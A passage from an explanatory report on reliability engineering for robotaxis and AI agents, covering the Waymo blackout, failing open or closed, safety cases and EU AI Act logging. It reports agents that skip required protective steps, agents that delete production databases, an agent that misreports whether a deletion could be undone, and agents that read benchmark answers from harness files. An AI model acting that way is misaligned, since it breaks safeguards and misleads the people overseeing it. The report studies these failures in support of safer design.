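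Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Dispatchers had faced a similar problem in June 2025, when they called the line five times without getting an effective response.

Most of the city's reports are from between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new passengers from getting in, but each car still had to find somewhere to park or cross the city to its depot, possibly through more dark junctions. The outage had also hit some of Waymo's facilities, so a common cause affected both the roads and the places the cars were returning to.

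Both filings come from parties with an interest in the outcome. Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety issue that needed new rules, while the city was asking for new rules. The city concedes that it's hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage itself, and that the great majority of that day's emergency calls didn't involve the cars.

### How a queue for help grows

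A simple model shows why the cars could manage for hours and then get into trouble quickly. Suppose there are N cars, each of which drives for T minutes on average between one question and the next, and that the remote staff can answer C questions a minute. If the cars ask fewer than C questions a minute, the staff can roughly keep up. If the cars would ask more than that, a queue builds up, and it keeps growing until the cars that are still moving ask only C questions a minute. At that point CT cars are moving, and the number of cars standing still is

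$$S = N - CT.$$

The average wait is S/C minutes. The numbers below are invented, since Waymo didn't state in its answer to the CPUC how many assistants were on duty. In this example, the staff can answer 40 questions a minute.

| Cars | Minutes between questions | Cars standing still | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 30 | very few | short |
| 800 | 15 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 800 | 10 | 400 | 10 minutes |
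| 1,600 | 15 | 1,000 | 25 minutes |

If the time between questions halves, the fleet goes from almost no delay to having a quarter of its cars standing still. If the fleet then doubles without more staff, five times as many cars stand still. A company that tests its remote support on a small fleet, or in a small outage, will see only the first row's result, which is almost no delay.

Real streets differ from this model in both directions. A car stuck in traffic reaches fewer dark signals, so it sends fewer requests. But a stationary car blocks others, and Smith noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. A car that has received an answer may still be unable to move because the car in front is waiting for one. Staff who take requests in order of arrival could therefore clear the jam much more slowly than staff who start with the car at the front.

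Whether stopping is safe depends on how many cars stop at once. Other drivers go round a single car that waits two minutes at a junction, but 200 cars doing this at the same time can block the streets that ambulances need, even though each car is following a cautious rule.

### What Waymo and its regulators did next

Waymo made two main changes. A sudden rise in queries from cars about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which notifies the cars there and reduces their queries.

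In the model, the second change increases T without adding staff. This makes sense because the cars' requests were all about the same event, so one human decision can replace hundreds of separate answers. But a mistake in the marking would then affect every car in the region at once, for example if the lights came back on in some streets before anyone updated the marking.

The fix is specific to power cuts. In an earthquake, the cars would need help with different problems, such as rubble, closed bridges or people in the road. Koopman argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake properly. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.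 Backup operations would not help if the phone networks were down, because the cars couldn't contact the remote operators.

San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that operators test in joint exercises and update as their fleets grow. It also asked for the duration and location of each stop, which Waymo treats as confidential. At a CPUC conference in January, Waymo had refused to give even the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the totals three weeks later.

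Both the DMV and the CPUC said they were looking into the outage. In July 2026, the city's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). A month later, the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and other parts of the state (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026).

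The DMV did order Waymo off California's freeways in November 2026, but over a different problem. The order followed what Waymo called recent encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

### What it means for an agent to stop

A software agent can stop instantly, because its harness only has to refuse the next tool call. Whether stopping is safe depends on what the agent was doing. If it stops halfway through updating a website it has taken offline, the website stays offline. An interrupted operation can also leave behind a lock that blocks others, as in the UndoBench task where a leftover file blocked Git.

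A safe state for an agent therefore has to cover the systems it works on. The harness might hold back unsent messages, release locks and restore the last version that passed a check. STRATUS comes close to this with its limited set of commands.

It is safer to leave the clean-up to ordinary code that works from a log than to let the agent do it before it stops. Having the agent clean up repeats the weakness of the Cruise design, because the agent would act on its own beliefs about what it had changed, and those beliefs may be what has gone wrong. Replit's agent, for example, was wrong about whether anyone could restore the database it had deleted.

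An agent can also abstain, which means declining to answer or to take a particular action. If q is the probability that the answer is wrong, H the harm a wrong answer does and B the cost of giving no answer, abstaining is worthwhile when

$$qH > B.$$

Estimating q is the difficult part. An agent that has misread the situation may also estimate that it's probably right, and so fail to abstain when it should. The Cruise car registered a side impact, not uncertainty about what it had hit.

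The remaining option is to hand over to a person, but this creates the same kind of queue that Waymo's cars faced. Suppose a company runs 500 agents and its staff can answer 150 questions an hour. On a normal day each agent asks a question every five hours, or 100 an hour in total, and the staff keep up. Then a service that all the agents use breaks down, and each agent asks a question once per hour of work. By the same formula, 350 of the 500 agents end up waiting, for an average of two hours and 20 minutes.

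Idle agents are often a less serious problem than 350 cars stopped in the road, because they may not be in anyone's way. They are a serious problem if they hold locks or if other people's work depends on theirs. The staff may also respond to the pressure by approving requests without reading them. This looks like an improvement in the formula, since they answer more questions per hour.

Grouping the questions works better, as it did for Waymo. If 300 agents need instructions while the payment service is down, one person can make a single decision for all of them. The harness should also send the evidence with each question. Cruise's remote staff had seen and heard the collision, but the people who handled the company's response got only the label "minor".

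### Failing open and failing closed

Waymo's cars stood still because the confirmation they had asked for didn't come. Any protective step, such as an approval, a virus scan or a backup, can be unavailable in the same way, and designers have to decide what happens then. The system fails open if the action goes ahead anyway, and fails closed if the action has to wait. When the power fails, an office door should usually fail open so that people can leave, whereas a bank vault should fail closed.

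| Protection that is unavailable | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote confirmation at a dark signal | A car may cross when it shouldn't | Cars block the junction |
| Scan of a report before an agent sends it out | Confidential data may leak | The report is late |
| Check that a repair manual is current | A technician may follow an old procedure | The pump stays out of service |

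The inequality for abstaining applies here too, with q as the chance that an unprotected action does harm. Suppose one report in 1,000 contains confidential data. If a leak is as bad as 10,000 late reports, the expected harm from sending a report unscanned equals that of ten late reports, so the system should fail closed. If a leak is only as bad as 100 late reports, the expected harm is a tenth of that from one late report, and failing open is better.

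Two things can make this calculation wrong. An attacker who can disable the scanner will do so when there is something to steal, so the risk during an outage may be far higher than one in 1,000. The harm from waiting can also rise steeply when many actions wait at once, as it did in San Francisco.

A system can fail closed for some actions and open for others. For example, it can fail closed for a payment and open for an edit to a draft, because someone can easily reverse the edit. A fallback can also fall between failing open and failing closed, such as a second scanner, or a rule that a car waiting at a dark signal moves to the kerb after a minute if it has a clear view of the way there. Designers also need to consider this when they choose a circuit breaker's prepared response, since a default of "approved" fails open.

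Systems sometimes fail open without anyone having chosen that behavior, as probably happened with the harnesses that printed an answer after a content filter had ended the run. This may be more common with agents than with ordinary software. A conventional program that gets an error from a scanner normally halts unless a programmer has specified otherwise, whereas an agent looks for another way to finish the task.

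In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on seven models tasks that required a protective step first, such as backing up a file before changing it, and made the protective service fail temporarily. Many agents went on without the protection and still produced the result the user had asked for. In the first set of experiments, agents dropped a protection after a failure in 50 runs, and 39 of those runs completed the task. A test that checked only task completion would have counted those 39 as successes.

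Agents also skipped required steps in about a third of the runs where nothing had failed, so outages weren't the only cause of lost protection. Clearer error messages didn't reliably help, and some agents continued after receiving trustworthy evidence that a check had failed. An agent's instructions are therefore a poor place for a rule about failing closed.

Ma and colleagues put the rule in software outside the agent instead. Their system, ARGUS, lists the conditions each sensitive action has to meet and checks them just before the action takes effect. The agent can use any tool to satisfy a condition. If the usual backup service is down, an exact copy made some other way will do, as long as it exists before the agent changes the file. All 97 losses of protection in this experiment happened in runs without ARGUS. Every sensitive action has to pass these checks, so one would expect no losses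 in runs with ARGUS if the checks work as designed.

When the protective service failed and ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, agents built on one of the models finished 26% of their tasks. When ARGUS also listed the unmet conditions and how to meet them, those agents finished 64%. For another model the figure rose from 78% to 100%, while two others gained little. The estimates are rough, with about 36 runs per model in each setup, and the interval for the largest gain just reaches zero. They still suggest that when a system fails closed, some tasks go unfinished because the agent isn't told what it can still do.

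The protection covers only actions that go through the gate. The request that deleted PocketOS's database would not have passed through a gate on the agent's official tools.

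## Evidence as a formal duty, from the Nimrod aircraft to the EU AI Act

A gate such as ARGUS checks a single action just before it takes effect. In aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, engineers often also have to produce a safety case before a system enters service. This is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the whole system is safe enough for a stated use.

Britain's Ministry of Defence had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one of the planes caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep some of the same kinds of evidence for AI systems it classes as high-risk, though it doesn't use the term "safety case".

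### A safety case for the factory assistant

Suppose the factory wants a safety case for its maintenance assistant (the figures here are invented). The claim might be that no more than one instruction in 500 is wrong in a way that could injure someone or damage a pump. The conditions of use limit this claim to 40 pump models, to qualified technicians, and to times when the manufacturer's list of current manuals is less than 24 hours old.

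The argument connects the claim to the evidence. If the current manual is right, a dangerous instruction can arise in two ways. Either the retriever supplies the wrong page, or the generator departs from the right one. So

$$P(\text{dangerous instruction}) \le P(\text{wrong page}) + P(\text{dangerous departure from the page}).$$

This holds even if the two failures tend to happen together, so the argument doesn't have to assume independence. The evidence for each stage might be:

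| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Every page belongs to a current manual | Nightly comparison with the manufacturer's list, and a gate that rejects unlisted pages |
| Retrieval | Wrong page for at most 1 question in 1,000 | 3,000 test questions, none of which retrieved a wrong page |
| Generation | Dangerous departure in at most 1 instruction in 1,000 | 3,000 instructions that technicians compared with the right page, finding no dangerous departure |
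| Ordering | The right part, ordered once | A code check on the part number, and an idempotency key on every order |

The number 3,000 comes from a standard calculation. If a stage fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Adding the limits for retrieval and generation gives the claim's limit of one in 500. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the total is at least 90%.

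If a technician takes five minutes to compare an instruction with its page, 3,000 comparisons take 250 hours. A claim ten times as strict would need ten times as many comparisons.

A reviewer can challenge this case because the test questions may be easier than the ones technicians ask, and the manual itself may be wrong. The reviewer can also object that the claim leaves out harm from correct instructions, such as when a technician follows them at the wrong pump.

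### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air during a routine mission over Helmand Province after leaking fuel reached an exposed hot pipe. The accident killed more British service personnel than any other single incident since the Falklands War. Haddon-Cave (2017) called it a "pure technical failure" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

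Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official inquiry. The safety case should have identified dangers like this one and shown that somebody had dealt with them. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a project team at the ministry drew up the safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

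BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. An open hazard still needs work, and an unclassified hazard has no risk rating. A hazard can be both, so adding the two percentages could count some hazards twice.

In the factory example, this would be like leaving the evidence column blank in two rows out of five. The document would still have a claim, an argument and a list of hazards, so it would look complete to anyone who checked only that the parts were there.

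Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to worry about an open hazard, and drawing up the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. He also found that BAE Systems had rushed the work and made errors of fact and analysis, and that QinetiQ had failed to check whether BAE had assessed the risks properly.

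Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence than it seems. By the calculation above, a fleet that had flown 300,000 hours without such a fire could still have a true rate of one per 100,000 hours. The aircraft had also changed. The RAF added in-flight refuelling equipment in 1982, and XV230 caught fire within minutes of using it. Flights before 1982 provided no evidence about that equipment.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts a similar point from the review, that an analysis of past incidents alone could have rated the space shuttle Challenger as safe the day before it broke up, or the Piper Alpha oil platform as safe the day before it exploded. Haddon-Cave concluded that there had been a "yawning gap between the appearance and reality of safety".

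### A reliability case for test cars

Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers write a reliability case before they give an AI system more autonomy. The case has seven headings: the intended function, the operating conditions, the definition of failure, the measurements, the test data, the monitoring, and the limits, including what should trigger a new assessment.

They insist on stating the definition of failure, the operating conditions and the evidence together, because each means little without the others. "No failures in 3,000 tests" is a weak claim if only a software crash counts as a failure. For an AI system, they would also count an unacceptable process as a failure even if the result is correct, such as when an assistant uses someone else's password to find the right manual page.

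Their worked example covers self-driving test cars on California's public roads from December 2017 to November 2019. A failure is a "disengagement", meaning the car leaves autonomous mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (compatible with no change) |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
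| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (compatible with no change) |

The raw counts are misleading. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo, but seven times as many per mile. The monthly counts also varied more than a simple random process would produce. Once Pan and colleagues widened the margins of error to allow for this, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from no change. In such cases, they recommend continuing to monitor instead of reporting progress.

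Cruise's disengagement rate clearly fell, but this was almost no evidence of how its driverless cars would behave in 2023. The definition of failure didn't cover what a car does after hitting someone. The measurements came from cars with a person ready to take over, and Cruise had four years to change the software before the crash. Pan and colleagues also warn that disengagement counts leave out dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over.

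### What one model update invalidates

Under Pan's rule that a team must retest whatever a change affects, three common changes in the factory would have these effects on the evidence:

| Evidence | New language model | New embedding model | Revised manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly comparison of revisions | Stands | Stands | Needs one new run |
| 3,000 retrieval tests | Stand, unless the model also writes the search queries | Expire | Expire for the affected pumps |
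| 3,000 checked instructions | Expire | Stand if the generator still gets the same pages | Expire for the affected pages |
| Calibration of the gate after the generator | Expires | Probably stands | Probably stands |
| Tests of the ordering tool | Need repeating for the format of the order | Stand | Need repeating for changed part numbers |

The new language model may be better than the old one, but the 3,000 checked instructions can't show this because they came from the old one. The gate needs new tests because the new model may make different mistakes. Technicians might also read the new model's instructions less carefully if they are more fluent.

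Repeating the 250 hours of comparisons would take one full-time technician about six weeks. If the supplier changed the model every six weeks, each set of evidence would be out of date at about the time it was ready.

The factory could keep using the old version for as long as the supplier offers it. It could also run the same 3,000 questions through the new model and have a program compare the part numbers, settings and order of steps with the approved instructions. If 80% matched, technicians would have to read only the other 600 answers, which would take 50 hours. This works only if the program's criteria for a match are sound. If the team keeps adjusting the prompt until the answers to those questions pass, the 3/n calculation no longer applies, because it assumes that the system hasn't been tuned to the tests.

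All of this depends on knowing that the model has changed. The harness should record the exact model version that produced each answer, and the supplier's contract should require notice of any change.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in certain regulated products. Because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

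A system that is already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes to an old design, possibly including changes that would fix its faults. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A recital of the 2024 Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning one that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects either compliance or the system's intended purpose. A model update planned from the start might not count. Pan and colleagues apply a stricter rule, because a planned update makes old test results just as doubtful as an unplanned one.

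Few of the systems in the earlier cases would fall directly under these duties. Road vehicles come under their own legislation, which will incorporate similar requirements later. The Omnibus treats machinery the same way and requires the European Commission to add matching rules by 2 August 2028. The factory assistant probably isn't high-risk either, because it advises technicians and isn't part of the pump. A system that ranks job applicants would much more clearly be high-risk.

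The EU AI Act's most detailed duty concerning reliability is automatic logging. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise it in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

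Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, require both a system's provider and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for an applicant who learns a year later that a system rejected her. The restriction to logs they control also matters for compound systems, because a model's supplier may hold the best record of what the model did.

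Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It mentions redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this, but doesn't make it compulsory or require the redundant parts to fail independently. Three copies of one model are redundant in an everyday sense but can fail together, as could PocketOS's database and a backup stored in the same volume.

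Article 14 covers human oversight. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people supervising a system must be able to interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so the designer has to. Suppose a recruitment system has sent 300 of its 500 rejection emails when someone presses the button. If the button stops only the model, the email program may still send the other 200. A better safe state would hold every unsent rejection until a person has looked at it.

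### Reconstructing a failure between two components

Suppose the recruitment system has a parser, which turns CVs into data, and a model that scores them. An update makes the parser report work experience in years, but the scoring model still interprets the number as months. An applicant with six years' experience now appears to have six months, and the system ranks her near the bottom.

Neither component reports an error, and a typed interface accepts the value because 6 is a valid number. If each component logs only the time of the request and whether it succeeded, an investigator will find two successes. To find the fault, the logs would need at least:

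- An identifier for each application that every component uses, so that the investigator can match the parser's output with the scoring model's input.
- The value as the parser sent it and as the scoring model interpreted it, including the unit.
- The version of each component, prompt and data format at that moment, which would show that the trouble began with the parser's update.
- The result of every check, including those that passed and those that should have run but didn't.
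- What the human reviewer saw, and what the reviewer decided.
- Any effect outside the system, such as a rejection email.

Engineers may want to leave personal data out of the log and store only a hash, a short code computed from the message. A hash can show whether a message has changed, but the investigator can't read the number or the unit from it. Pan and colleagues accept that companies may need to protect sensitive content, as long as enough information remains to reconstruct the event. The readable values could go into a separate store with restricted access.

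Logging a random sample saves space and still reveals widespread faults, but it leaves most individual cases without a full record. If the system handles 10,000 applications a day and logs 1% of them in full, a fault that affects every application will appear in about 100 logs on the first day. But if one applicant complains, there is a 99% chance that her application wasn't logged in full.

appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, recommends a log of each use together with version records for the data and a unique identifier for the process that produced the model. These would help with the second and third items on the list, but the human reviewer's part is harder to capture. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* contends that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems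 do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that exists only in name. A log of the Cruise car's software, for example, would not explain why the remote centre called the collision minor.

The details will depend heavily on standards that are still in preparation. National standards bodies voted on a draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Adam Leon Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that it had reached the final draft stage. A European standard that builds on it, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment in May 2026 and is due to be published on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities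 presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

The European draft goes further than the Act in some ways. It counts the absence of an expected change as an event, which would cover a check that never ran. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, it also requires companies to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

However, CEN defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to verify that a system was operating in line with the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition without showing which component caused a failure. For example, if the mismatch between years and months had been there from the start, the recruitment system would still be operating in line with the version on the market.

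### Safer systems or thicker files

Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases could be useful after the Nimrod disaster. He called the Nimrod safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident, because a proper analysis would have had to consider fuel near a hot pipe. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the review proposed replacing safety cases with shorter, clearer "risk cases" that an organisation would write for itself.

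A legal duty can also make a company disclose evidence it would otherwise keep to itself. Waymo, for example, gave its totals for the San Francisco blackout in its answers to a regulator. Traceability requirements, such as those in DO-178C, can make developers notice code that serves no purpose.

The opposing argument is that people who have to produce a file will put their effort into the file. Technicians might do more good if they spent the 250 hours correcting the manuals instead of comparing instructions. Nancy Leveson has also argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe. Required logs don't help if nobody uses them. The agents in Wang's failed runs similarly had evidence that they didn't act on.

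After the Nimrod disaster, the British government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, but not the proposed new name for safety cases, and set up a military aviation regulator in April 2010, according to the UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The rules and the certification process also changed, so any later improvement in safety could have several causes.

How well a duty to provide evidence works depends heavily on what happens when evidence is missing. The Nimrod kept flying with 40% of its hazards still open. If an open hazard had automatically grounded the aircraft, the safety case would have worked as a stage gate. But the people writing it would then have had a strong reason to mark hazards as closed, so someone else would need to decide when a hazard is closed. An independent adviser is not enough, since the Nimrod project had one. The AI Act lets providers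 assess their own compliance, without an outside body, for most of the sensitive uses it lists.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs, at a point when there is no finished model to test.

Companies could use fault injection to measure how well their reviewers work. Someone would plant ten gaps in a draft safety case, such as a missing hazard or a test of an old model, and count how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers find only four, they have probably missed many of the real gaps too.

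## Whether the methods transfer to agents and to general AI

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, applied older engineering methods to agents. They derived twelve metrics from what aviation, nuclear power, car making and similar industries require of a reliable system, and used them to test 15 models. Reliability rose much less than accuracy did.

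It is less clear whether the methods could work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Reliability engineers start from a specification, and nobody knows how to write one for a system that is valuable because it does things nobody has thought of.

### Twelve metrics in four groups

Rabanser and colleagues found the same four concerns in all of the industries, despite the large differences between them. American aviation rules, for example, address consistency by requiring flight-critical software to execute deterministically.

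| Group | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Compliance with rules, severity of violations |

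All twelve run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. One from each group shows how they work.

**Outcome consistency.** Run an agent several times on the same task, and let $\hat{p}$ be the share of runs that succeed. The score for that task is

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2,$$

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

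Suppose two maintenance assistants each get 60% of jobs right. One always succeeds on 60 of 100 pump models and always fails on the other 40, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other has a 60% chance on every pump and would score about 0.23 on average with five runs. The first is easier to make safe, because the control program can refuse the 40 models it fails on. But the second gains much more from retries. If a gate could recognise a right answer, five attempts would raise the second assistant's success rate to 99%, while the first would stay at 60%. Rabanser and colleagues concede that consistency is unwelcome in a brainstorming tool, and it can also be a drawback for anyone who relies on retries or votes.

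**Prompt robustness.** This compares accuracy on reworded requests with accuracy on the originals:

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on reworded requests}}{\text{accuracy on original requests}},\,1\right).$$

An agent that falls from 70% to 56% when users make typos and abbreviate words scores 0.8.

**Brier score.** After each task the agent states its confidence $c$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score over N tasks is

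$$1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

If the agent is 90% confident about two jobs and gets only one right, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.81, and the score is 0.59.

**Safety.** The two safety metrics combine into one score. If v is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule, and w the average severity of those violations on a scale from 0.25 to 1, the score is

$$1-vw.$$

This can rank the more dangerous of two agents higher, which few people would accept. An agent that destroys a database in one task out of 100 scores 0.99, while one that makes a minor refund error in five tasks out of 100 scores 0.9875. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging hides rare disasters, but their safety score is itself an average, so it hides them too.

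### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

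Each agent attempted every task five times. Further runs used reworded requests, faulty tools and altered data formats. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

On the project's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' average accuracy over the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Their overall reliability, the mean of their consistency, robustness and predictability scores, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

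The latest version adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and the result still holds. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability improved a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The new version also corrects the formula for outcome consistency, which originally gave zero to any task with mixed results. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded three times out of five. Four readers independently noticed the mistake.

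The four groups have not improved together:

- Agents chose much the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.
- Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more.
- Recent models break fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds are still the commonest violation on τ-bench.
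- Rewording a request still matters. The agent with the highest overall reliability scored 0.84 for prompt robustness, so it lost about a sixth of its accuracy when the wording changed.

### How much reliability has really lagged

Two of the dashboard's pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, allow a closer look at what changed between two OpenAI models released about four months apart:

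| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Safety (reported separately) | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points and reliability by 8, but reliability started closer to a perfect score. Accuracy closed 48% of its remaining gap, and reliability closed about 41%. So it isn't clear that reliability lagged by much on this benchmark.

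A different problem points the other way. The predictability score is the Brier score, which depends on accuracy even though Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. Imagine an agent that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, but knows its overall success rate a and states that as its confidence every time. Its Brier score is

$$1-a(1-a).$$

At GPT-5.5's accuracy this gives 0.837, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.844. At GPT-5.2's accuracy it gives 0.761, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, so it would have done better to report one fixed number. The new model has improved, but by this measure it is only slightly ahead of an agent that knows nothing about individual jobs. (It does have some ability to rank them. A randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%.)

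Predictability also accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in overall reliability between the best and worst agents on the dashboard, so some of that gap reflects differences in accuracy. Consistency differs by only 0.10 between those two agents, and robustness by 0.02. The finding that models have become much more capable without becoming much steadier still holds after correcting for this, and is probably slightly stronger.

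GPT-5.5 is also much less consistent on open-ended work. Its consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model.

### Faults that the tests leave out

Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to faults, which is surprising given the double payments and repeated emails in earlier experiments. The scores may be high because the test is easy. Rabanser and colleagues start a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the fault injector then makes up to three attempts of its own to recover, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail about one time in ten, so an agent would encounter a fault in only about 2% of its calls. In a task with 20 calls, it would have roughly a 35% chance of encountering any.

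In the same pseudocode, a call that ends in a fault never runs, so a timeout always means the request had no effect. The test therefore leaves out the hard case for an agent, where a request takes effect but the reply is lost.

The test harness also had faults. Princeton University found three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including opening the file that held both the question and the answer. Some agents went directly to websites that host a copy of the benchmark. A missing software import in the same harness made agents fail every task with an Excel file. Fixing these faults changes the scores even if the models stay the same.

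Tests of this size can't measure the rate of rare disasters. Running 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs. If none of them had a serious violation, the 3/n rule would put the rate of such violations below about 2.3% per run, whereas aviation's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even the 2.3% figure assumes that the runs are independent, which repeated runs of the same tasks are not.

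Rabanser and colleagues believe their metrics could have revealed the risk of the Replit deletion beforehand, because an analysis of error severity would identify irreversible actions. But the analysis would identify them only if the tests gave the agent a live database and told it not to change anything. Customer-service tasks about flights would not have revealed the risk.

To calculate reliability in the classical sense, engineers need a definition of failure, a known range of demands and a fixed set of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think all three are still missing for agents, and they offer the metrics as something to measure in the meantime.

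### Achiam and Byrnes on specification

Some people in AI safety think supplying these missing pieces is mainly a matter of effort. Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI would be safe enough if its builders adopted the practices already used in other engineering professions. He considered himself worried about existential risk, but thought others with that worry were making a very stupid mistake by rejecting those practices wholesale. In 2022 he added that the most important task was to write a specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages setting out how the system should behave and how much error is acceptable in each area of use.

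Steven Byrnes, who researches AGI safety, replied to him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm. His colleagues there built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He did early design studies himself and doesn't claim to be an expert on their work, but he saw how they went about it:

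1. They know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters.
2. They know the conditions it will meet, such as temperature, vibration and sabotage.
3. They understand how it works well enough to calculate its performance from the tolerances of its parts, including what happens when a part fails.
4. They compare those calculations with simulations and laboratory tests. The tests produce large amounts of data, because a mismatch with the calculation can reveal something that nobody had thought of.
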